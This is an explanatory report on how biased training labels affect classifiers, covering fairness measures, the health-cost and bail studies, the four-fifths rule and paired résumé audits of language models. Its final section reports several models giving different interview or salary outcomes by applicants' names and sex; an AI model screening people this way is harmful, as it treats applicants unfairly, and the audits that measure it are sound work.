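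A network's decisions can depart from the bias in the data more than its scores can, because reversing borderline decisions lowers accuracy only slightly. Suppose the records list 45% of applicants with a certain profile as qualified. Rejecting them all is the most accurate decision, and accepting them all instead loses only 10 correct answers per 100 people. If these applicants make up a tenth of group B, and group B is half the population, accepting them raises group B's selection rate by 10 percentage points and lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point.

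### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The choice among equally accurate models matters in US law, where a firm can be liable if it passes over an alternative that would serve its purpose as well with less disparate impact. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that, because many models can perform equally well, firms should have a duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory ones before they deploy a model.

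Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that when base rates differ, equal selection rates rule out only the very highest levels of performance. For example, the invented school from the first section selected 50% of group A and 32% of group B, and was right about 160 of its 200 applicants, or 80%. A rule that accepted all 70 qualified applicants, plus 30 unqualified ones from group B, would select half of each group and be right about 85%. But the school could apply that rule only if it already knew who was qualified. If a firm replies that no better model can exist because fairness and accuracy inevitably conflict, the theorem refutes that claim, but it does not show that anyone can find a better model using the available features.

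Finding the best alternative is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time. But Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about its population can efficiently find one very close to the best, so the difficulty is a weak reason not to look for one.

They also tried a simple search, retraining standard models up to 100 times with new seeds or resampled data. They picked the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, then measured its gap on another. On Adult, a dataset used to predict whether people earn over $50,000, the search reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average model. One type of model also became more useful to the firm, by a measure that rewards true positives and penalizes false ones, but another became less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was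 already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

Critics of a duty to search have objected that the search could go on forever, since one more model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. After each new model, the firm calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next one will beat the best so far, and multiplies it by the largest improvement still possible. The firm can stop when the product falls below the cost of training another model, relative to the value of reducing the disparity, and can show a court its calculation.

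The paper, revised in May 2026, reports tests on public income, employment and mortgage data. The team trained about 4 million small models for an estimated $165. Among models produced by the same procedure, the largest and smallest gaps in selection rate were frequently about 20% apart, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one improved the gap by hundredths of a percent.

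The 20% figure describes the extremes of thousands of models, so a typical firm should expect to gain less from a search, perhaps closer to the results on Adult. Hays and colleagues also drew only 3,000 records for each experiment, whereas a lender may have millions. They expect models trained on more data to vary less, which would shrink the gains further. But retraining with a new seed is the crudest kind of search. A firm can also change the features or train directly for a smaller gap.

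Anyone who runs a search has to test the model it selects on fresh data. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that accepts everyone listed as qualified in a firm's old records and everyone in its new ones. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no disparity on the new ones, but it would be useless for the next applicant. A more ordinary model can also pass both checks if it has memorized enough of the records.

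Biased labels limit the search more seriously, because the search considers only models that match the observed labels about as well as the original did. In the two-group example, the correct model matches 85% of the held-out labels, and the model that rejects all of group B matches 90%. A firm that uses the second model and is willing to give up at most four points of accuracy would discard the correct model as unfit for its business.

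### What remains after the protected attribute is deleted

Deleting the protected attribute looks like a more direct way to stop a model from copying a bias. Whether it works depends on what the remaining features reveal. In the two-group example, a model that copies the records gives qualified members of group A a score of 1 and those of group B a score of 0.4, a penalty of 0.6. Once the developer deletes the group column, the score with the lowest error for a qualified applicant is:

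1 − 0.6 × (probability of belonging to group B, given the remaining features)

Suppose the only clue to an applicant's group is their surname, which indicates the right group 95% of the time and has nothing to do with merit. A qualified applicant scores 0.43 with a typical group B surname and 0.97 with a typical group A surname. The average gap between qualified members of the two groups is 0.49, so 81% of the original penalty remains. The few members of group A who have typical group B surnames are penalized too.

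For two groups of equal size, a clue that is right with probability a preserves a share (2a − 1)² of the penalty. A clue that is right 80% of the time preserves 36%. If there were no clue, every qualified applicant would score 0.7, and the bias would vanish from the ranking. Deletion can therefore work, but only when no feature or combination of features in the data is a good proxy.

Such data are unusual. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, lists postal codes and magazine subscriptions as possible proxies for race, and notes that mentioning softball, polo or sailing on a résumé can signal gender, race or class. Amazon abandoned an internal recruiting program that had downgraded graduates of women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

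Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher whose advice Matthews reports, recommends leaving the protected attribute in during training and afterwards removing whatever the model learned from it. In the surname example, the group column accounts for the whole penalty, so attaching any of it to surnames would not improve the fit, and removing the column's effect removes the penalty. This is easiest in a model whose parts add up, and much harder in a deep network. Caruana also warns that deleting the attribute beforehand makes the remaining bias harder to detect. His approach is legally awkward, though, because US lenders may not consider race or sex in their decisions, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin.

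A firm could also exploit proxies deliberately. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black and colleagues cite two credit-scoring models that always make the same predictions, but one model's predictions are explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments. A firm that wanted to preserve a disparity could deploy the second model and defend it as neutral.

### When a model is more biased than its data

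A model can also be more biased than its data, which researchers call bias amplification. The term goes back to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues on programs that describe what is happening in photographs. According to Matthews, cooking was over 33% more likely to involve women than men in the dataset, and the trained model increased the disparity to 68%.

The threshold that can protect group B is also part of the explanation. Suppose women are two-thirds of the cooks in a set of photographs, and some pictures leave the cook's sex unclear. A model that gives those pictures a two-thirds probability of showing a woman matches the data, but if it has to name one sex, it is most accurate when it always answers "woman", which raises the share labelled "woman" from 67% to 100%. The threshold of one half had the same effect on group B in the two-group example. Scores can exaggerate a rate less,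 because a group's mean score can exceed the recorded rate by at most √(e/g).

The measure uses the training data as its baseline. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model assigning a label to men and women at different rates counts as amplifying bias only if those rates differ from the ones in the training data. Franglen's program could therefore have scored close to zero. The survey also describes a later refinement by Wang and Russakovsky, which accounts for different base rates of the protected attribute.

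More recent theory treats amplification as a result of how developers build a model. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare a single model trained on two groups with separate models trained on each group. They define amplification as a larger difference in test error between the groups under the single model. This "bias" is a difference in prediction error, so their results do not directly concern selection rates.

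Subramonian and colleagues analysed ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, and a simplified neural network. In both, a shared model can amplify the error gap even when the groups are equally large and the data contain no misleading correlations. A suitable penalty on the weights, or stopping the training early, can reduce the effect, but adding parameters does not always close the gap. Experiments on artificial data and on coloured images of handwritten digits agreed with the theory. Subramonian and colleagues caution that the mechanisms may differ in real, nonlinear networks, but they cite an earlier study of image classifiers by Hall and colleagues in which amplification also varied greatly with model size, training time and the amount of data.

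### The claim that survives

A network must reproduce a bias in its labels if the bias affects a large group, the features reveal who belongs to that group, and the network's squared error on the biased records is close to the minimum. Its average score for the group is then within √(e/g) of the biased rate, where e is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds the minimum and g is the group's share of the records. The claim is weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because a bias that moves nobody across the cut-off doesn't change which decisions are most accurate.

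## How can bias be detected when the test labels carry it too?

An auditor who distrusts the recorded labels needs evidence from another source. In the best-known case, an algorithm used across American health care passed a calibration test on the label it was trained to predict but failed the same test on a better label.

### The health-cost algorithm

US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to choose the patients, and by industry estimates they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one of these algorithms gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put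 patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for its program, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

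Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to score above it. An auditor checking for equal rates might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results, and compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. This happened because hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately had to understate Black patients'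 needs.

To estimate the effect on the program, the team simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure probably overstates what a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict, and only swapped white patients for Black ones.

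A more realistic estimate comes from models that the team trained on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost (the cost model) and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions (the health model). The cost model's highest-ranked patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for the health model's, so a developer who validated on costs would have picked the cost model. But the cost model's highest-ranked patients accounted for 10.5% of chronic conditions, against 14.8% for the health model's.

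The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. This was a trial, and the paper left the change to the product for a future version. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the manufacturer as Optum, a health services company. According to news reports reproduced in the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying hospitals were meant to combine the score with other information, above all a doctor's expertise.

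The study had data on that defence. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, so the doctors had corrected very little. In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose, not just one company's, have the same bias.

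### How label errors distort each measure

The invented school from the first section, which satisfied equalized odds, can illustrate how biased labels affect each fairness measure. Suppose the records wrongly list 5 of group B's 20 qualified applicants as unqualified. The measured values for group B depend on which 5 applicants are mislabeled.

| Group B | Correct labels | 5 errors at random | 5 errors, including all 4 qualified people the school rejected |
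|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| True-positive rate | 80% (16 of 20) | 80% (12 of 15) | 100% (15 of 15) |
| False-positive rate | 20% (16 of 80) | 24% (20 of 85) | 20% (17 of 85) |
| Qualified share of those selected | 50% (16 of 32) | 38% (12 of 32) | 47% (15 of 32) |

Random errors do not change the true-positive rate, but they make a false-positive gap appear where none exists. The case in the last column is more worrying because it resembles a classifier that has learned its selectors' prejudice and rejects the same people they marked down. An auditor would find a true-positive rate of 100% in group B against 80% in group A, and might conclude that the school was too generous to group B.

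*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, distinguishes bias preserving fairness measures from bias transforming ones. A classifier that reproduces the records perfectly always satisfies bias preserving measures, such as equalized odds and calibration. It fails demographic parity, a bias transforming measure, whenever the recorded outcome rates differ between groups, so somebody has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.

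The main example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 when the pandemic prevented A-level exams. It adjusted predicted grades to fit each school's past results. Strong students at schools with poor records therefore received lower grades than they deserved, and these students were disproportionately poor or from ethnic minorities. The algorithm succeeded at reproducing past results. After a public outcry, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead.

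Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as prevent new discrimination. An organization that uses a bias preserving measure for decisions about people may therefore have to justify that choice. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias transforming measures where the law aims to reduce inequality. Their argument also applies when the labels are accurate. For example, past exam results may correctly record what students achieved after years of unequal schooling, and relabelling them would not remove that inequality. Whether a classifier should compensate for it is a legal and political question.

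### Which constraints survive mislabelling

Developers often use a fairness measure as a constraint during training, and here too the kind of error matters. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) analysed a firm that accepts everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off, which may differ between groups. The firm chooses the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy a fairness constraint on its biased records. Liao and Naghizadeh then worked out whether those cut-offs would still satisfy the constraint on correct data.

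| Error in the records | Equal selection rates | Equal true-positive rates | Equal false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified members of the disadvantaged group listed as unqualified | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| Unqualified members of the advantaged group listed as qualified | Survives | Generally fails | Survives |
| Scores too low for qualified members of the disadvantaged group | Fails | Fails | Survives |

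Equalized odds depends on both of the last two columns, so each kind of error can make it fail. The reasoning for the top row is the same as for the random errors at the invented school.

A fairness constraint can hold despite biased labels and still do harm. When the records understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, the firm raises the cut-off for both groups and turns away good applicants from each. Having no constraint may be worse, though. In a test on credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh took the recorded repayment rates as correct and then lowered those of Black borrowers to simulate bias. Without a constraint, the most profitable rule excluded all Black applicants even at fairly low levels of bias, but every constraint they tried prevented this.

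Like Blum and Stangl's result on equal opportunity, these findings about mislabelling hold only if the errors are random.

### When equal selection rates do harm

Demographic parity is not a safe default, even though equal selection rates hold under both kinds of mislabelling in the table. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) give a strong example of why, from lung cancer screening, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. A scan can save a life, but it also costs money and can lead to needless biopsies. One risk model recommends screening above a 2% risk of lung cancer, which they treat as the point where expected benefits equal expected costs. In the trial data they used, 74% of Black people were above that threshold, compared with 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people.

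A health service that screened 62% of every group would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2%, even though the scan would do many of them more harm than good. It would also have to stop scanning Black people with risks between 2% and about 2.6%, who would benefit. Some members of all three minority groups would be worse off. Equalizing the share of cancers that the rule misses has a similar effect, because it requires thresholds that range from 1.1% for Hispanic people to 2.3% for Black people.

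The argument is convincing if the risk estimates are right. Coots and colleagues treat biased labels as a separate concern and note that a model predicting years of life gained from screening could reflect racial differences in life expectancy that stem from income or geography. If a model understated one group's risk, a lower threshold for that group might offset some of the error. So an auditor who finds unequal selection rates still has to find out how much of the difference in recorded outcomes is real.

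### More records with the same bias

People often respond to a biased model by gathering more data. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested this approach in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* using active learning, in which an algorithm picks which unlabelled cases people should label next. Some versions direct the labelling towards whichever group the model currently serves worse.

One experiment used the Adult census data, in which about a third of men but only a tenth of women earn over $50,000. The researchers treated income as a biased stand-in for something like economic contribution. To simulate the target label, they changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high until women had high labels at the same rate as men. Each run started with 10 recorded labels and acquired up to 200 more, and the researchers scored the model on both the recorded and the target labels.

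As one fairness-aware method collected labels, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank on the recorded labels but widened on the target labels. Measured on the recorded labels, the model also appeared less accurate for men, when it was in fact less accurate for women, so a method designed to help the worse-served group would have helped men instead. A developer who chose among the five collection strategies by their fairness on the recorded labels would have picked the one that was least fair on the target labels.

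The same patterns appeared with 1,471 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. Annotators are more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it is in African American English. Li and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case by using, for each tweet, the label from the annotator with the largest such bias. The income experiment also used simulated target labels. The study shows that more data can mislead a developer in this way, but we can infer little from it about how often that happens.

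### Better labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they had a second label that was closer to the target. To run the test, an auditor groups people by score and compares the average of the second label between racial groups at each score. Choosing the second label is harder than running the test. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so it may miss illnesses in people who see doctors less often. An auditor can sometimes still use an imperfect label safely by working out the direction of its errors. In this case, the remaining error probably made Black patients look healthier than they were, so the true gap may have been larger than the measured one.

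If no second label exists, an auditor can commission one for a sample. The tweets show how much the instructions can matter. Their better labels came from majority votes among at least three people, whom researchers had told to judge the context and not just the presence of particular words. A sound procedure would be:

1. Draw cases at random from each group, including people the classifier rejected.
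2. Have assessors label them without seeing the original labels or, where possible, any sign of group membership.
3. Calculate the classifier's error rates for each group on the new labels.
4. Compare the old labels with the new ones to estimate how often the records are wrong, separately for people with high and low scores.

The last step also allows a correction to the full dataset. If the records mislabel a fraction u of a group's qualified members and a fraction v of its unqualified ones, rearranging the earlier formula turns the recorded share of qualified people, q, into the true share:

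p = (q − v) / (1 − u − v)

In the earlier two-group example, the records list 20% of group B as qualified. If a sample showed that u is 60% and v is zero, the true share would be 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. This corrects the group's overall rate but does not identify which members are qualified. For that, the auditor has to rely on the relabelled cases.

New labels are expensive, so sample size matters. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for choosing between candidate labels. On the health-cost data, it could identify the least biased of three labels from a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. However, choosing among labels a hospital already holds is easier than creating new ones.

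An auditor who has no better label can still reason about which features are likely to do harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider two people with the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. The police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely than the other to commit another crime, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model then improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

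More generally, they prove that dropping a feature from a model that is linear in it reduces the squared error on the target if the feature's correlations with the recorded label and with the target have opposite signs among people who are alike in the model's other features. The auditor can measure only the correlation with the recorded label, and has to assume the sign of the correlation with the target and defend that assumption.

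### Outcome tests

Outcome tests compare what happens to people from different groups after they are selected. Unusually good exam marks among the women and minority students at St George's, for example, would have been a clue that the panel had discriminated. Similarly, if police searches of one group turn up contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence.

The test can fail even when outcomes are recorded perfectly, because it compares averages, while discrimination occurs at the cut-off. Suppose a school admits applicants according to their chance of graduating, and 100 people from each group get in.

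| | Lowest chance accepted | Students at that minimum | Students with a 90% chance | Graduation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 50 | 50 | 75% |
| Group B, same standard | 60% | 75 | 25 | 67.5% |
| Group B, higher standard | 70% | 75 | 25 | 75% |

Group B has fewer very strong students, which lowers its average graduation rate whatever the standard. When both groups face the same standard, group B therefore graduates less often, and the test falsely indicates that the school was lenient towards it. When the school demands more of group B, the graduation rates are equal and the test does not detect the discrimination.

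The solution is to compare only people at the margin. An auditor of a scoring algorithm can do this directly, since the scores show who was close to the cut-off. The comparison of patients with equal health-cost scores was in effect an outcome test of this kind. Human selectors leave no such scores, so economists have tried to infer who was at the margin from differences between strict and lenient decision-makers.

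Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, point out that even a valid test at the margin cannot detect accurate statistical discrimination, in which a decision-maker uses race as a correct guide to average risk. Such a test can detect prejudice and false stereotypes, but it cannot measure the total disparity among people who pose the same risk.

### Recovering the outcomes of people who were rejected

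Measuring that total requires outcomes for everyone, but the records usually have them only for the people selected. In US bail hearings, for example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The records show any misconduct by released defendants, meaning a failure to appear in court or a new arrest, but they can't show what detained defendants would have done if released.

Arnold and colleagues solved this for New York City by using the courts' near-random assignment of cases to judges. Judges working in the same court at the same time see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. If a judge released everyone, no outcomes would be missing, and the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would equal the rate for the whole population. No such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolated from the lenient ones. For example, if judges who release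 70% of defendants see misconduct in 20% of those cases, and judges who release 85% see it in 27.5%, extending a straight line through those points gives a rate of 35% when everyone is released.

They did this separately for Black and white defendants, and used the results to compare how judges treated defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained among defendants with equal misconduct potential. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of the economics literature, notes that the method therefore captures statistical discrimination as well as prejudice.

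Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same idea to a classifier. They trained a model on released defendants, without using race, and set it to recommend release for 73% of all defendants, the city's actual release rate. For each race, they had to extrapolate the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released, and the share who would do so and whom the algorithm would release.

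| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |

The bottom row is the middle row divided by the top row. A similar calculation for defendants who would not commit misconduct gives a gap in release rates that also disadvantaged Black defendants but was too small to distinguish from zero. Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, which was about three-quarters of its overall gap of 10.4 points.

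An auditor who looked only at released defendants would have got an answer 1.2 points lower, so the missing outcomes did not matter much here. They could matter more for an employer or a medical school that accepts a small minority of applicants, but the extrapolation would then extend much further beyond the observed data and be less reliable.

The method recovers missing labels but does not correct biased ones. Misconduct includes new arrests, so if the police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the records would be biased even if a judge released everyone. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could explain some of the difference in measured risk. Their estimates take such differences as given and measure only what the bail decision adds.

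In a later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use the extrapolated outcomes to repair a model. Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly every other input also differed in a way that raised their scores. They estimated each difference, subtracted it from the input and fitted a new model. A conventional model had given Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The new model removed that gap and, because it corrected for the missing outcomes, reduced the squared error by 12.1%. However, the adjustment requires each defendant's race, so a court system that adopted the model to avoid a disparate impact claim might face one for disparate treatment.

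## What can an auditor learn by querying a model from outside?

The bail and health-cost studies needed outcomes or better labels for thousands of people, but Collier's test at St George's did not. He compared the program's scores for two versions of one candidate, so a difference in merit could not explain the 18-point gap between them. An auditor can run the same kind of test on any model that accepts queries, even with only black-box access, which means without seeing the model's weights, code or training data.

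Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm makes the decision. People accused of discrimination may lie about why they preferred one candidate, or may not know, and nobody can rerun their judgment with one fact changed. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of any candidate and see how the decision changes. Reading the code is not enough, because "to know what an algorithm will do, one must run it". The argument depends on conditions that the Rotterdam case below tests.

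Auditors have four main ways to use such access:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate comparison | Decisions about a pool of people, and each person's group | A ratio or difference between groups |
| Paired test | Cases to submit in two versions | How often the answer changes, and in whose favour |
| Automated search | The model's input fields and their possible values | Examples of pairs that the model treats differently |
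| Simplified copy | Many queries and the model's answers | A readable rule that approximates the model |

### Comparing selection rates

The simplest method uses only counts. To apply the four-fifths rule from the 1978 US guidelines, an auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's and looks for ratios below 80%. *Questions & Answers*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 85%, 80% and 75%, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

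The ratio measures the size of a gap but ignores how easily the gap could have arisen by chance. A significance test does the reverse. For two groups of n people each, with selection rates r₁ and r₂ and an average rate r, the usual statistic is:

z = (r₁ − r₂) / √(2r(1 − r)/n)

If the two groups really had equal chances, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. The two tests can give opposite verdicts:

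| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 50 of 100 | 5,000 of 10,000 |
| Selected from group B | 38 of 100 | 4,500 of 10,000 |
| Ratio of rates | 76% | 90% |
| z | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Significance test | Gap could be chance | Gap is not chance |

The denominator of z shrinks as the pool grows, while the ratio stays the same. At the small pool's rates, the gap would be significant with about 132 applicants in each group. In the large pool, chance is not a credible explanation, and 500 more members of group B would have been selected if the group had been selected at group A's rate.

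Under the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), the section that contains the four-fifths rule, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 67%, but four selections are too few to support a conclusion. The agencies preferred the ratio for everyday use because a significance test on a small sample will often miss a large real difference. An auditor with a computer has no reason to choose between the ratio and a significance test, and should report both.

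The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The EEOC's example is a rule against hiring people with arrest records that disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 94%, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio. Any model that accepts at least 80% of every group passes the four-fifths rule, however unequal its rejection rates are.

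An auditor should compare rates at the classifier's own output, because other steps in the process can offset its discrimination in the final result. The guidelines start with the whole hiring process, and if the overall result shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually leave the individual steps alone. At St George's, late admissions through clearing made up for some of the program's discrimination, so a check on the final intake could have missed it. The guidelines also don't require comparing combinations such as Black women and white men, so a model can pass separate tests for race and sex while treating one combination badly.

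The four-fifths rule is losing its official status. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow for liability based on unequal effects alone. In December 2026 the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports a 2–1 vote. The EEOC cannot repeal disparate-impact liability itself because it comes from a statute, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained when the agency announced its plan. Employers can therefore still face claims over unequal selection rates, but with less official guidance on how large a gap is too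 large.

### Paired tests on human selectors

Unequal rates can have causes other than discrimination, because the people in two groups may differ in many ways. A paired test removes those differences. The auditor submits two versions of one application that differ only in a signal of a protected attribute, and counts the pairs that receive different decisions.

Researchers first used the method to test people's decisions. Sanders, Raju and Emmanuel (2025), in *Beyond unconscious bias*, describe a British study from the early 1990s in which Esmail and Everington sent pairs of matched CVs, one with an English name and one with an Asian name, for 23 junior hospital posts. The hospitals shortlisted neither candidate for 11 posts, both for six, and only the candidate with the English name for the other six.

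Only the six split decisions are evidence of whether the name mattered. If names made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all six would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. So even a tiny paired test can be informative, though 23 posts are too few to estimate the size of the effect well. The test was also risky because it involved trying to fool real employers, and the authorities arrested the researchers and charged them with making false applications.

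Economists later ran much larger studies, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarizes the two best-known American ones. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applications with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names in Boston and Chicago. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and in 2022 reported a within-employer gap of 1.6 percentage points.

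### Paired tests on language models

Employers now use language models to screen applicants, and a researcher can send a model as many fictitious résumés as the budget allows without deceiving anyone. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. The researchers asked 14 models to answer in one word whether to offer each candidate a phone interview.

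For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs, the name made no difference. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To check it against chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which extends the reasoning about the hospital posts to larger numbers. If b and c are the two counts of split decisions, the statistic is:

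(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here it is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine of them favoured Black names, two only narrowly, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most also favoured women. The table gives the gaps for five models in percentage points:

| Model | By race | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 towards white names | 1.92 towards men |
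| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 towards Black names | 2.12 towards women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 towards Black names | 0.18 towards women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 towards Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' later training for good behaviour caused it. This is plausible, but they did not test the cause, and the panel contains only one model from 2023.

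A net gap can also understate how often a name changes a model's decision. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.01 points overall. Its decision changed with the name in 3,643 pairs, 15% of the total, and the reported gap implies that roughly 1,460 of those changes favoured the white name. A model could have no net gap and still reject many people because of their names, so an auditor should report the number of changed decisions as well as the net gap.

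Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated cases one at a time, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four cases together. None of the 36 comparisons they planned before collecting data was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, with a racial gap of 0.2 points, small enough to be chance. This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, since a one-point gap in one model can easily disappear in an average of five.

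In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested salary estimates using 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates as an ordinary recruiter were $899 higher for men on average. Gao and colleagues had found almost the opposite for interviews, where newer models tended to favour women. The two results are compatible if a model can favour women when choosing whom to interview but men when estimating salaries.

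Keita and colleagues also describe a 2025 audit by An and colleagues, in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Testing for race or sex alone would have obscured that pattern.

The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that instructions to avoid bias worked almost perfectly in a simple test. When they added a real company's name, location and culture description, the same instructions failed to prevent gaps in interview rates of up to 15%. Keita and colleagues report that these gaps favoured Black and female candidates. An audit that used only a bare prompt would have missed the bias that appeared in a more realistic setting.

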